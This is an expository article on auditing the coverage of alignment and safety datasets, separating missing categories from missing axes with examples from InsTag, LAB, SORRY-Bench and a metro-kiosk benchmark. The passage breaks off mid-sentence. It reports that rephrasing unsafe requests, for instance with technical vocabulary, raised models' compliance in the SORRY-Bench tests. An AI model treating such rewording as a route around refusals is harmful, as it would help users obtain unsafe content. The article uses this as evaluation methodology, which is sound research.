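# Missing Axes and Missing Categories in Taxonomies of Alignment Datasets

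## How a tag-based audit of an alignment dataset works

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous, mostly unsorted corpus, a phase called pre-training. Its developers then train it on an alignment dataset, a much smaller collection of examples that show how it should answer people. Whoever chose those examples may have left things out, and the usual way to find out what is missing is to label every item and count the labels.

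The labels belong to a tagging scheme, or taxonomy. A scheme has one or more axes, which are ways items can differ, such as topic. Each axis has a list of values, or categories, such as medicine, law and cookery. A coverage audit checks which categories a dataset fills and how evenly. This is a sensible procedure, but the counts cover only what the scheme records.

### What the data looks like

Most alignment data consists of demonstrations or preference pairs. A demonstration is an instruction with a good response, which the model learns to reproduce word by word in supervised fine-tuning. For example, the instruction might be "Convert this soup recipe from four servings to six", and the response would be the converted recipe. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. The prompt might be "Explain a mortgage to a twelve-year-old", the preferred response might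 compare it to borrowing money for a bicycle, and the rejected one might open with the word "amortisation". Training then makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind of answer than the rejected kind.

Safety data differs in subject and can take either format. It pairs prompts that are risky, or look risky, with the responses the developers want. For example, a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages, and the assistant declines and offers to help the user raise their suspicion openly.

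### From items to counts

An auditor must first decide what counts as one item: a prompt, a response or a whole conversation. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) audited two large open sets of demonstrations, Tulu-3-SFT-Mix (0.94 million items) and SmolTalk (about 1.1 million). They used Magpie, a framework that labels items with a language model. Magpie normally uses only the first exchange between user and assistant, so they rewrote its prompts to include the full history. Preference pairs complicate the choice, because one prompt comes with two responses. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) labelled the prompt for its task and scored each response separately with a reward model, which estimates how much people would like an answer. In four of their five datasets, the reward model disagreed with the recorded preference in 20–30%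 of pairs, which labels on the prompts alone would not have shown.

The auditor next chooses the tags, either fixing the list in advance or building it from the data. Magpie has a fixed list of twelve task categories: coding and debugging, reasoning, information seeking, brainstorming, creative writing, advice seeking, maths, planning, editing, role playing, data analysis, and "other". It has separate fields for difficulty, language, safety and prompt quality. Some researchers skip tags and have an algorithm group texts by numerical similarity. *From Tags to Trees* (2026) argues that such clusters are hard to interpret, because it is hard to tell whether the texts in a group share a subject or only a writing style.

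People can label a few hundred items by hand, but auditors use a model to label a million. Models sometimes return labels in a form that software cannot read. In the Tulu and SmolTalk audit, the failure rate stayed below 3%, which is good, but 3% of a million items is still 30,000. Long conversations were one known cause of failure, so the unlabelled items may well contain a disproportionate number of them.

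A labelling model that is free to invent tags will produce many names for the same thing, and someone has to merge them. Lists of instructions need the same merging. *SynthDCB* (2026), which concerns test tasks for device control rather than alignment data, reduces 854 instruction texts to 172 intents by merging synonyms and ignoring specific settings. "Dim the lamp to 40%" and "set the light to 60%" would presumably become one intent. This is a problem only if the percentages matter, since the counts won't show any difference that the merge removed.

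Counting the tags is easy. Tulu was 36% maths, 25% information seeking and 15% coding. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice seeking together made up about 10% of Tulu, compared with roughly 30% of SmolTalk.

Counts alone cannot show whether 10% is too little, because that depends on a target. Ideally the target is the population of conversations that the trained model is meant to handle, but auditors often use another dataset, a reference corpus or a written statement of goals instead. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a written statement of goals, with a tool called GoalCover. A language model questions the developer about the goal and breaks it into subgoals, and an evaluator model then scores every training item from 0 to 1 against every subgoal. The subgoals have to be checked separately, because the average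 over all of them can look acceptable while one has almost no support. To test the tool, the researchers took a set of US congressional bills with summaries and removed the bills that contained health-related words. The mean score for healthcare terminology fell from 0.232 to 0.022, while the score for general legislative summaries barely changed. This is decent evidence that the tool detects when a listed subgoal loses its data. The test does not cover subgoals that nobody wrote down, since the researchers had listed healthcare terminology before they removed the bills.

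The last step is to fill the gaps by collecting more items, relaxing a filter or having a model write new ones. The gains in these studies are modest and hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Djuhera and colleagues first built a mixture of about 80,000 high-quality items from samples of Tulu and SmolTalk, and found that their quality filter had cut information seeking to 12%. They put back 3,000 items from categories with few items, using slightly looser quality rules. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then improved from 66.6% to 69.5% on a test of school maths and from 48.8% to 51.2% on a coding test, but did slightly worse on instruction following. Its average over all 14 tests rose from 48.33 to 48.55.

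Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested filling gaps and discarding data, separately and together, on a financial report summarisation task, with a model grading the summaries out of five. Training on the original data gave a score of 3.77. Adding generated items raised this to 3.92, while instead discarding items that matched the goals poorly raised it to 4.12. Doing both gave 4.20. Removing unsuitable data therefore helped more than filling gaps, at least on this one task with one model.

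Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) describes a dataset in which many topics still had few examples after broad collection. The researchers fine-tuned a model, had a stronger model compare its answers with reference answers, and generated new instructions to target the weaknesses it found.

### InsTag: a list that grows out of the data

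The best-known example of open-ended tagging is *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which gave ChatGPT the user queries from 17 open datasets, one at a time, and asked it to name the intentions behind each query and briefly explain every tag, without a list to choose from. For the query "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy", the tags were "food recommendation", "quantity" and "health", which mix subject matter with a constraint on the form of the answer. The models involved are long out of date, but *From Macro to Micro* (2025) adapts the same tagging prompt.

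The raw output was a mess of over 100,000 distinct tags (an earlier passage of the paper puts the number at over 12,000). Lu and colleagues cleaned it in four stages:

1. They dropped every tag that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541.
2. They removed differences of capitalisation, punctuation and word ending, so that "Information Retrieval" and "information_retrieval" became one tag. This left 7,157.
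3. They grouped tags with nearly the same meaning, such as "request for information" and "additional information request", by comparing numerical representations of the phrases. This left 6,587, the "6.6K tags" of the paper's abstract.
4. They looked for tags that almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem", and used 1,772 rules to merge such groups.

The order matters for anyone looking for gaps, because infrequent tags are removed before similar ones are merged. Suppose ChatGPT had described one intention in five different ways, 15 times each. All five tags would fall below the threshold and be removed, even though the intention occurred 75 times. Much of what the first stage removed was surely noise, but some of it was probably rare, genuine kinds of request that a coverage audit should keep.

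The quality checks have a related limitation because they covered only tags that were present. GPT-4 judged the tags on a query to be correct in 96.1% of cases, and the meaning of a tag to be stable across queries in 86.6%. Three people checked 40 cases and, by majority vote, found no errors. Nobody checked systematically for missing tags, and Lu and colleagues concede that ChatGPT may have missed some applicable ones.

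They then defined two measures. The diversity of a dataset is the share of all tags on the list that occur in it at least once. A dataset that contains 3,300 of 6,600 tags has a diversity of 50%, no matter how many items each tag has or how evenly the items are spread across the tags. The complexity of a dataset is its average number of tags per query.

They then used both measures to select training data. They pooled four datasets, with 306,044 items in total, and sorted the items by number of tags. They went down the list and took each item that added a tag not yet seen in that pass. Whenever they reached the end, they started a new pass, until they had 6,000 items. The selected items covered every tag in the pool and averaged 16.56 tags each, compared with 4.48 for the whole pool.

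A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on these 6,000 items scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten. Vicuna, the closest competitor built on the same base model, scored 6.39 after training on about 125,000 items. The new model therefore roughly matched Vicuna with about a twentieth of the data. Its small lead means little, because three rounds of grading gave it 6.49, 6.46 and 6.38.

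It is less clear that tag coverage explains the improvement. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues held the number of items at 6,000 and the average number of tags per item at five, and varied only the coverage. Scores rose overall but were roughly flat between 50% and 90% coverage, and a random sample already covered 71.9% of the tags. Scores also rose with the number of tags per item, at least when the differences were large. But in that experiment Lu and colleagues counted tags per conversation, and a conversation with more user turns has more queries to tag. The sampling procedure did not hold length fixed, so choosing heavily tagged items may also have favored longer conversations.

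"100% coverage" means all the tags that occur in the four pooled datasets, so if none of those datasets contained a certain kind of request, its absence could not lower the score. *From Tags to Trees* makes a different criticism, that InsTag's tags are too coarse to capture the specific entities and constraints in a complex instruction. The prompt in the InsTag paper partly supports this, since it asks ChatGPT for "coarse-grained tags", although the paper calls the results fine-grained.

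### LAB: a tree designed in advance

In *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, people draw up the taxonomy before most of the data exists. It is a tree with three main branches: knowledge, foundational skills (maths, coding, language and reasoning) and compositional skills, which combine the other two, as in writing a company-wide email about the last quarter's results. Each branch divides into single tasks, the leaves, and every leaf holds a few handwritten examples. A curator who sees that a task is missing adds a leaf under the right branch, with one to three examples.

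A "teacher" model then generates more examples. For skills, it writes new questions for each leaf, filters them, answers them and grades the answers on a three-point scale. For knowledge, it also works from source documents, so that the examples need not depend on what it learned in training. The teacher works leaf by leaf because, Sudalairaj and colleagues argue, a teacher given a random mixture of examples tends to produce too many of the kinds of question it generates most readily and too few unusual tasks. Their tree yielded 1.2 million items, split almost evenly between knowledge and skills.

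The resulting models did well for their time. One with 7 billion parameters scored 7.66 on MT-Bench, against 7.34 for the best rival on the same base model. That comparison doesn't isolate the taxonomy's effect, because LAB also changed the training schedule and used a different teacher. The paper also doesn't test its claim that the tree makes missing tasks easy to identify, though the claim is plausible.

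For an audit, the important difference between InsTag and LAB is the source of their category names. InsTag's list includes only tags that at least 20 queries carried, so it cannot contain a category that is empty across the whole collection. An audit using these tags can show only that one dataset lacks something another has. A LAB curator can name a task that has no data and then supply the data, but somebody has to think of the task first.

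### What "gap" can mean

Auditors use the word "gap" for situations that need different remedies. The simplest is a category that the scheme lists but that has few or no items in the dataset. In the four general preference datasets that Djuhera and colleagues compared, for example, editing, role playing, brainstorming and planning each typically made up only 2–6% of the data. An auditor can see this kind of gap from the counts and fill it by adding items in that category.

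Even then, a low count is not always a fault. The fifth dataset in that comparison, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only coding items because its maker wanted a coding dataset. Its empty categories are a problem only if someone expects it to train a general assistant by itself.

A missing category is a value absent from an axis's list. A topic axis might have no entry for veterinary medicine, for instance, even though users will ask the model about their pets' health. A missing axis is a way conversations differ that the scheme does not record at all, such as the number of turns in a dataset tagged only by topic. Neither omission appears as a zero in the counts, so an auditor who adds examples to every sparse category can still leave both unfixed.

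## The difference between a missing category and a missing axis

A dataset might contain 1,000 single-turn conversations (one user message and one reply), spread evenly over ten topics. If the scheme records only topic, an audit will find 100 items in every category and no gaps.

If users also ask about an eleventh topic that nobody listed, the corrected list has eleven categories and the dataset fills ten of them, or 91%. If instead the ten topics are complete but real conversations come in three lengths (one turn, two to five turns, and six or more), there are 30 combinations of topic and length, or cells. The dataset fills only the ten single-turn cells, or 33%.

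| What the scheme left out | Cells in the corrected scheme | Cells filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| One topic | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| A three-value length axis | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| One topic and the length axis | 33 | 10 | 30% |

Adding a topic creates one new cell beyond the original ten, while adding an axis multiplies the number of cells. At 100 conversations per cell, filling the gap therefore takes 100 more conversations for the missing topic and 2,000 more for the missing length axis.

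These percentages give every cell equal weight, but cells are rarely equally important, so a missing axis isn't automatically the larger omission. If the eleventh topic made up 20% of real conversations and only 5% of conversations ran past one turn, the missing topic would be the bigger problem.

### The definitions

We can represent the scheme's k axes as functions f₁, f₂, …, fₖ. Each function fᵢ takes an item and returns one value from a list Vᵢ. If f₁ is topic, V₁ might contain medicine, law and cookery, and f₁ would return "law" for a question about a lease.

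*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy in almost the same way, as a set of dimensions, each with at least two "characteristics". Every object has exactly one characteristic on each dimension. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) still describes taxonomies by their dimensions and characteristics. Software testers make a similar division when they list a program's parameters and then the values to try for each.

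A category is missing when some item in the target population has a true value on axis i that is not in Vᵢ. The function still has to return a tag, so it gives the item a wrong one or "other".

An axis g is missing when it meets two conditions. Over the target population,

H(g | f₁, …, fₖ) > 0,

and g bears on the purpose of the audit. Here g is one more function, such as length, that the scheme could have included. H is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about g that remains once someone has read all the recorded tags. Its unit is the bit, which corresponds roughly to one well-chosen yes-or-no question.

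Suppose that, within every topic, half of real conversations have one turn, a quarter have two to five, and a quarter have six or more. Someone who knows the topic can find the length category by asking "Is it one turn?" and, if the answer is no, one more question. Half of conversations need the second question, so the average is 1.5 questions and H is 1.5 bits. If instead the topic determined the length, so that every cookery conversation had one turn and every coding conversation had six or more, H would be zero and a separate length tag would add nothing. Most pairs of axes fall between these extremes, and normalized mutual information (NMI) measures their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

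The entropy condition is very easy to meet. For example, topic tags don't determine whether a message has an even number of letters, and that property has about one bit of entropy, but hardly anyone would want an audit to record it. The second condition therefore has to exclude most candidates, and applying it takes judgement.

Nickerson and colleagues address the same problem by asking the designer to fix a "meta-characteristic", a broad statement of what the taxonomy is about, from which every dimension should follow. In their example of classifying computers, a taxonomy for buyers who care about processing power would record things like memory and processor speed, while one for buyers who care about using the machine would record things like the interface. Both could be good taxonomies, though each leaves out dimensions the other needs. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know whether a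 model keeps track of earlier messages needs a length axis, but one who wants to know whether the training data mentions tax law may not.

Nickerson and colleagues also say that a useful taxonomy should be "comprehensive", which they note can mean either that it classifies every known object or that it includes every dimension of interest. The ten-topic scheme has a place for every conversation, so it can be comprehensive in the first sense without being comprehensive in the second. An auditor who reports "full coverage" without saying which sense applies is likely to mislead readers.

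### Why the definition refers to the target population

H should be calculated over the target population, where it is 1.5 bits in the example. All 1,000 conversations in the dataset have one turn, so there is no uncertainty about length and H over the dataset is zero. An auditor who relied on that zero would find no fault with the scheme, even though the dataset has no long conversations.

Conversation length is a constant unrecorded axis in this dataset. It varies in the target population, but the scheme doesn't record it and every item in the dataset has the same value. Adding a length column won't help, because all 1,000 entries would be "one turn". An auditor has to compare the data with something outside it to see the problem, and fixing it requires collecting longer conversations.

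The dataset's items differ along a varying unrecorded axis, but no tag records the difference. Suppose 950 of the conversations had one turn and 50 were longer. The model would then have seen some long conversations in training, and an auditor could add length tags to the existing items. The auditor might find that all 30 cells were filled, or that all 50 long conversations were about coding. In the second case, the dataset would fill at most 12 cells (the ten single-turn cells and the two for longer coding conversations). Topic counts alone could not distinguish the two cases.

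Auditors often cannot calculate H accurately because they lack a good sample of the target population. They can still show that H is above zero by finding two kinds of conversation that regularly occur in real use and have identical tags but different lengths. Finding such a pair is easier than thinking to consider length in the first place.

### Colour and red

In philosophical terms, an axis is a "determinable" and its values are "determinates". Colour is a determinable, and red and blue are determinates of it because they are specific ways of being coloured. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson introduced the terms in 1921.

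Johnson's *Logic, Part I* starts from the traditional rules for dividing a class into smaller ones. The smaller classes must exclude one another, together cover the whole class, and follow a single basis of division, such as colour or size. A missing category breaks the rule about covering the whole class, but a missing axis breaks none of the rules. For example, a list of ten conversation topics can satisfy all three even if the scheme has no axis for length. This is probably why people who check a taxonomy carefully, list by list, can miss an absent axis.

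According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, determinates of one determinable normally exclude each other when they are at the same level. A surface cannot be red all over and blue all over at the same time, but it can be red and circular, since circular is a determinate of shape. An auditor can therefore ask whether one item could have both of two tags. No item can have both "one turn" and "six turns", so those tags belong to one axis, but an item can have both "law" and "six turns", which suggests two axes.

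This test is useful but fallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sauce that is both sweet and sour, although both are tastes. A question about a surgeon's negligence is likewise about both medicine and law, although both are topics. It then helps to ask whether the values are comparable. Medicine is arguably closer to biology than to law, but it makes no sense to ask whether medicine is closer to law or to six turns. Johnson used "incomparable" as a sign that two qualities belong to different determinables. Philosophers dispute whether every family of determinates allows such comparisons, so this second test is also a rule of thumb.

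Anything that has a determinable must also have some determinate of it. If an object is coloured, it has a particular colour, whether or not anyone has noted it. Likewise, every conversation has some number of turns. Johnson made this point about adding adjectives to a description. When a botanist narrows "plant" to "plant with two seed leaves", plants already had some number of seed leaves, even though the extra detail seems to come from outside. The new adjective belongs to a determinable that was "present from the start, though suppressed". Similarly, items already have values on a missing axis, but the scheme leaves those values out.

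Some axes don't apply to every item. Johnson noted that some plants have no corolla (the ring of petals), so they can't be classified by its form. Similarly, a text-only conversation has no image resolution. Such an axis needs a "not applicable" value, or labellers will have to invent an answer.

Determinables also come in levels. Scarlet is a determinate of red, and red is a determinate of colour. In the same way, veterinary medicine is a determinate of medicine. The tag "medicine" doesn't specify whether a question is about people or animals, so the entropy H of detailed topic given broad topic is above zero. Taken literally, the entropy condition would therefore count detailed topic as a missing axis. It's better to treat "medicine" as a coarse category and split it within the existing topic axis. A missing axis should belong to a different determinable from all the recorded axes, as length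 would in a scheme that records only topic.

### Working back from a list of types

Many schemes begin when someone looks through the data and lists the types of item that seem to occur, without first choosing axes. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld worked out how to find the axes behind such a list, in a discussion of a 1936 book by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim.

Lazarsfeld, in *Some Remarks on the Typological Procedures in Social Research*, described an "attribute space" with one axis for each attribute, in which every object has a position. A type is a region of that space. Hempel and Oppenheim had used the word "reduction" for putting several combinations of attributes in one class. Lazarsfeld added the reverse operation, "substruction", which takes a finished list of types and works out which attributes, and which reduction, could have produced it. He did not assume that whoever wrote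 the list had worked this way.

Take a list with three types of conversation: "quick question", "tutoring session" and "editing job". Two attributes could lie behind it. One is what the user wants, which is either to learn something or to improve a text. The other is length, either one turn or several. That gives four combinations:

- learning in one turn is a "quick question";
- learning over several turns is a "tutoring session";
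- improving a text in one turn is an "editing job";
- improving a text over several turns is also an "editing job".

The list thus records length when the user wants to learn but not when the user wants an edit. The entropy condition covers this case, because "editing job" doesn't specify the length, so H is above zero. A scheme can therefore lack an axis for only part of the range it covers.

If the third type had been "one-off edit", an edit over several turns would have had no type at all. Lazarsfeld recommended substruction for finding omissions like this and types that overlap. He applied it to a colleague's list of four types and got nine combinations, two of which the list did not cover. He thought these two called for further research.

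Merging combinations can be reasonable when some of them hardly ever occur, or when the difference between them is irrelevant to the research question. Lazarsfeld called the second reason pragmatic and thought it was the most important in practice. But a list merged to suit one question may not suit an audit. For example, a team that divides up editing work may have no reason to separate short jobs from long ones, while an auditor of training data may have a good reason to do so.

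Substruction has two limits. First, more than one attribute space can fit the same list, as Lazarsfeld acknowledged. "Quick question" and "tutoring session" might differ in length, or in whether the user wants an answer or an explanation, so the auditor has to check each candidate against the items. Second, substruction can recover only attributes that the list at least partly reflects, so nobody could recover length from the names of ten topics.

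### What each omission leaves behind

Items from a missing category tend to fit the existing categories badly. If the topic list has no entry for animal health, a question about a limping dog goes into "other", or into "medicine" if the labeller has to choose a named topic. An auditor can look for a large "other" group, or for items on which two labellers disagree, and read those items. Either sign can have other causes, such as garbled text or vague labelling instructions, but both still give the auditor particular items to check.

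A missing axis doesn't make any items fit badly. In the dataset of 1,000 conversations, every conversation has the right topic label and the "other" category is empty. A better labelling model would assign the same tags. Any six-turn conversations added to the dataset would also fit the existing topics, since a long conversation about law is still about law.

However, the "other" group can reveal a missing category only if the dataset contains some items from that category. If nobody collected a question about animal health, none will turn up in "other". An auditor can get around this by applying the same scheme to a sample of real conversations, where questions about limping dogs should appear in "other" or as poor fits. The long conversations in that sample would still receive ordinary topic tags, so tagging them would not expose a missing axis. To find one, someone has to read the conversations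 for features the tags don't cover.

### Estimating what has not turned up

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much of a population belongs to categories that a sample has not yet included. Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* uses garden birds as an example. Someone logs the first thousand birds they see and records no nightingale, although nightingales occasionally visit. Using the observed share to estimate the probability of seeing a nightingale would give zero, which is wrong.

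The solution is surprisingly simple. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, showed that the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately

n₁ / N,

where N is the number of animals in the sample and n₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. He credited the underlying formula to Alan Turing, hence the name Good-Turing.

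Suppose an auditor draws 500 real conversations at random and gives each one a topic tag, adding new topics as they appear. If 15 topics occur exactly once, an estimated 15/500, or 3%, of further conversations will have a topic that is not yet on the list. If only one topic had occurred once, the estimate would be 0.2%, and the auditor would have much less reason to keep looking for new topics.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why this works. Imagine removing each item from the sample in turn and checking whether its tag occurs among the rest. The tag will be absent only if it occurs once in the full sample. The share of items with such tags therefore estimates the probability that the next item will have a tag not yet in the sample.

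Good-Turing estimates can be rough. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* includes a simulation that draws 100 numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, five times. In each run, about 90% of the possible numbers never came up. The formula's estimates ranged from 84% to 96%, which is tolerable for such a small sample. Estimates of how many different numbers existed were much less reliable, ranging from 575 to 2,450 when the true number was 1,000. An auditor should therefore use Good-Turing to estimate the share of conversations with unlisted topics, and be wary of any estimate of how many such topics there are.

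The formula also needs a random sample, which most alignment datasets are not. In the dataset of 1,000 conversations, every topic occurs 100 times, so n₁ is zero and the estimated share of unseen topics is zero. That result comes from the curator's decision to collect 100 of each, so it isn't evidence about what users ask. Cleaning the tags can also distort the estimate. Lu and colleagues dropped every InsTag tag that occurred fewer than 20 times. The formula would always give zero on the cleaned list, because every tag that occurred once has been removed. Leaving synonyms unmerged can raise the estimate, because one topic under five names can look like five rare topics.

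Even with a perfect random sample and clean tags, Good-Turing estimates only the unseen values of the axis the auditor is counting. If the auditor runs it on topic tags, it gives the same answer whether the conversations have one turn or fifty. The auditor could run it on length as well, but would first have to decide to record length, and no estimate from the topic counts can show that length is missing.

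### Both faults in one set of tests

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) examined ten earlier datasets for *SORRY-Bench*, a set of prompts for testing whether models refuse unsafe requests, and found both kinds of omission. They criticised the datasets' coverage of topics and their neglect of how requests are worded. SORRY-Bench is a test and not training data, but the same questions of coverage apply to both.

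Some topic lists had no category for legal advice or political campaigning, although other researchers tested for both. Of the lists' weaknesses, only these absent topics are missing categories in the plain sense. Some lists had coarse categories, such as "Illegal Activities", where others separated theft from drug use. There were also sparse cells, which any tally by topic would show. Across the ten datasets, there were less than a third as many self-harm prompts as fraud prompts.

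Wording was a missing axis. AdvBench, one of the ten datasets, phrases all its unsafe prompts as commands, so grammatical form is a constant, unrecorded axis in that dataset. Real users also phrase requests as questions, but counting AdvBench's prompts by topic could not show that questions were missing.

Xie and colleagues found their new topics and their new axis, wording, in different ways. For topics, they merged the existing lists, split the broad categories, and had GPT-4 sort the old prompts into the result, with prompts that fitted nowhere going into "Others". Four of the researchers read these and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one, repeating the process until all four agreed that no more changes were needed. The final list had 44 topics. Wording produced no such leftover prompts, because a command about fraud and a question about fraud both fit under fraud.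 They took the idea for that axis from earlier studies in which wording had changed how models responded. This is only one case, but it is what we would expect from the definitions.

They then wrote or collected ten prompts per topic, 440 in all, and deliberately phrased every one as a command. Next they rewrote the whole set in 20 ways, varying style, language and other features, which added 8,800 prompts. Together with the original wording, that makes 21 forms and 924 combinations of topic and form. The original 440 prompts cover all 44 topics but only 44 of those combinations, or about 5%.

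Each rewritten prompt keeps its original request, so a difference in the results should come from the wording. When Xie and colleagues tested eight models this way, six complied less often with requests phrased as questions, by up to 13 percentage points. More technical vocabulary raised compliance in all eight, by 8 to 19 points. The effect of language varied greatly between models. These models are now old and the exact figures are out of date, but the results were good evidence that wording mattered to the purpose of the test, which is the second condition for a missing axis.

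A fall in compliance is harder to interpret than a rise. Some rewrites were so difficult to read that most models answered with nonsense, which SORRY-Bench counts as a refusal. Low compliance on those prompts may mean only that the model did not understand them.

SORRY-Bench's improved scheme still has limits. Each item is a single request, so the number of turns never varies and is not recorded. The scheme also puts all 20 variations in one list, although they differ in more than one respect. A user can write in French, make spelling mistakes and ask a question in one message, but SORRY-Bench applies only one variation at a time.

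## Mixed lists, dependent axes and relabelled axes

A missing category is easy to tell from a missing axis when a scheme is only a list of ten topics. But in real schemes, it is sometimes unclear whether a label is a category, an axis or a bit of both.

### Lists that mix several axes

*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests whether language models can run a ticket kiosk in a metro station. Its 955 cases come from six metro systems, and each belongs to one of eleven categories: Routing, Fare, Disruption, Accessibility, Cultural, Policy, Multi-turn, Adversarial, Temporal, Tool-Hallucination and Compound Stress.

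"Fare" describes what the passenger wants to know, "Multi-turn" the structure of the conversation, and "Adversarial" the passenger's intent. A case where a passenger asks for a fare and then changes the number of tickets fits both "Fare" and "Multi-turn", but it can go in only one.

Some of the actual cases overlap in this way. In one Multi-turn case, the passenger needs an elevator, which is an accessibility matter. In an Adversarial case that recurs in all six systems, the answer key gave the fare for two adults instead of one. The error changed no scores because fare accuracy isn't scored in Adversarial cases, but this also means that a model can get the fare wrong in those cases without losing points for fare accuracy.

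The benchmark's categories still serve their purpose, which is to show where models struggle. A simple script that called the tools in a fixed order scored 93.5 on Routing and 52.1 on Temporal. But a list like this causes problems when someone uses it for a coverage audit. Hendriks also fine-tuned small models on 600 examples and reported how much of each category those examples covered, including 54 of the 67 available Multi-turn cases. A reader can't tell from that figure alone how many of the 54 were about fares.

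An invented example shows how much a mixed list can hide. Suppose a dataset has 300 kiosk conversations, 60 under each of five labels: Routing, Fare, Accessibility, Policy and Multi-turn. Every label looks well filled. But suppose the 60 Multi-turn conversations are all about routing, and the rest all have one turn. Separating topic from turns gives this table:

| Topic | One turn | Several turns |
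|---|---|---|
| Routing | 60 | 60 |
| Fare | 60 | 0 |
| Accessibility | 60 | 0 |
| Policy | 60 | 0 |

Three of the eight cells are empty, although none of the five original labels was. Adding more Multi-turn conversations might not fill them, since the new ones could also all be about routing. All 60 Multi-turn conversations in this dataset are about routing, but real passengers would also ask about fares or accessibility over several turns. Topic is therefore a missing axis for conversations with that label, because the label doesn't determine the topic in the target population.

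Mixing axes does harm when each item can have only one label. InsTag's open tags also mix subjects with constraints, but a query can have several tags, so using one doesn't exclude another.

The test that separated "law" from "six turns" can also identify a mixed list. If two labels could both be true of one item, and neither contains the other, they probably belong to different axes. The second condition excludes pairs such as "medicine" and "veterinary medicine", where one label contains the other.

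Items with several topics, such as the question about a surgeon's negligence, are still the main exception. An auditor can check how many of the other labels a label can combine with, as well as whether two labels are comparable. Law sometimes overlaps with medicine, but "Multi-turn" can combine with every topic on the list. "Multi-turn" also has an opposite, "single-turn", that describes all the remaining items, while medicine has no such opposite because "not medicine" isn't a topic.

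"Accessibility" is harder to place because it can be a value on two axes. It is the topic when a passenger asks whether a station has an elevator. When a wheelchair user asks for a fare, the topic is fares, and accessibility is something the passenger needs. An auditor who cares about both axes should record them separately.

Designers differ in how they label items that have several topics. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages by topic and told their labelling model to choose each page's most prominent topic. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, allowed an optional second label on each axis. A second label keeps more information, but the counts can add up to more than the number of items.

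Wettig and colleagues also gave their model rules for separating topic from format (the kind of page). For example, an excerpt from a book about a first date goes under "Social Life", not "Literature", and a research paper about the law is not a "Legal Notice". Rules like these are worth writing down because people can still mix up two separate lists when applying them.

### Axes that apply to only some items

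The question "Which tool did the model call?" has no answer for a conversation without a tool call. An auditor can add a "not applicable" value, but must then choose carefully whether to calculate percentages out of all conversations or only those with a tool call.

Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 190 use a search engine, 10 use a calculator, and the rest use no tool. Calculator conversations make up 1% of the dataset but 5% of the conversations that use tools. The 5% is more useful to an auditor checking whether the tool examples are varied enough, because the 1% mostly reflects how rarely any tool comes up.

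Hendriks had the same issue when checking how closely the 238 test cases resembled the training cases. The check compared pairs of start and end stations, which only 149 of the test cases had. Of those 149, 59 (40%) had a pair that appeared in no training case. Dividing by all 238 would have given 25%, but that would treat every case without a pair as if it had a match in training.

Dependent axes also create impossible cells. For example, a taxonomy might have ten topics, a yes-or-no axis for tool use, and an axis for which tool, with three tools and "not applicable". That gives 80 cells, but half are impossible, such as "no tool used" with "calculator". An auditor who counted those as gaps could never report more than 50% coverage.

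An axis like this is close to a subdivision of one category. If the scheme already records whether a conversation uses a tool, adding "which tool" splits the "yes" value, much as "veterinary medicine" splits "medicine". An auditor could fairly call the absence of "which tool" either a missing axis or a coarse category. If the scheme doesn't record tool use at all, tool use is a missing axis, and the auditor should add it before adding "which tool".

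The models in the kiosk test typically made three to seven tool calls per case, so "which tool" often has several answers. A yes-or-no tag for each tool works better there than a single list.

### Continuous axes cut into bins

Conversation length is a number, but audits usually divide it into bins. If the bins are one turn, two to five turns, and six or more, a dataset could have many conversations in the top bin, all with six to eight turns, while real users regularly reach 40. The scheme then seems to lack a category for very long conversations.

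The "six or more" bin is too wide, but strictly speaking no category is missing, because the bin covers a 40-turn conversation. The usual signs of a missing category therefore won't appear. Long conversations won't end up in "other", and labellers will have no reason to disagree about them. A category would be missing if the bins had a gap, such as "two to five" followed by "seven or more", which leaves out six-turn conversations.

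Very badly chosen bins can make a recorded axis almost as useless as a missing one. If the bins for conversation length were "under 50 turns" and "50 or more", nearly every conversation would get the same tag. The simplest precaution is to store the exact number and choose the bins later.

Qualities that someone has to judge have no exact numerical value. Hojel and colleagues labelled web pages by the education a reader would need, using four levels: general audience, high school, undergraduate, and graduate or expert. A page for eight-year-olds and an ordinary newspaper article would presumably both count as "general audience". An auditor looking for children's material would have to split that level and relabel its pages.

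The boundaries between such levels can also be vague. Hojel and colleagues compared their labelling model with two other models using a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agree on 85% of pages and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. On a random sample of pages, kappa was 0.88 for broad subject but only 0.52 for technical correctness, whose levels include "mostly correct" and "highly correct". Kappa was also 0.88 for education level, so a judged scale can have fairly clear boundaries.

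### Axes that only restate other axes

Suppose an auditor already records each conversation's topic and proposes a second axis for vocabulary, with the values "technical" and "everyday". If nearly all the coding conversations are technical and nearly all the cookery ones are everyday, the new axis mostly repeats the old one.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures this overlap. For two axes X and Y,

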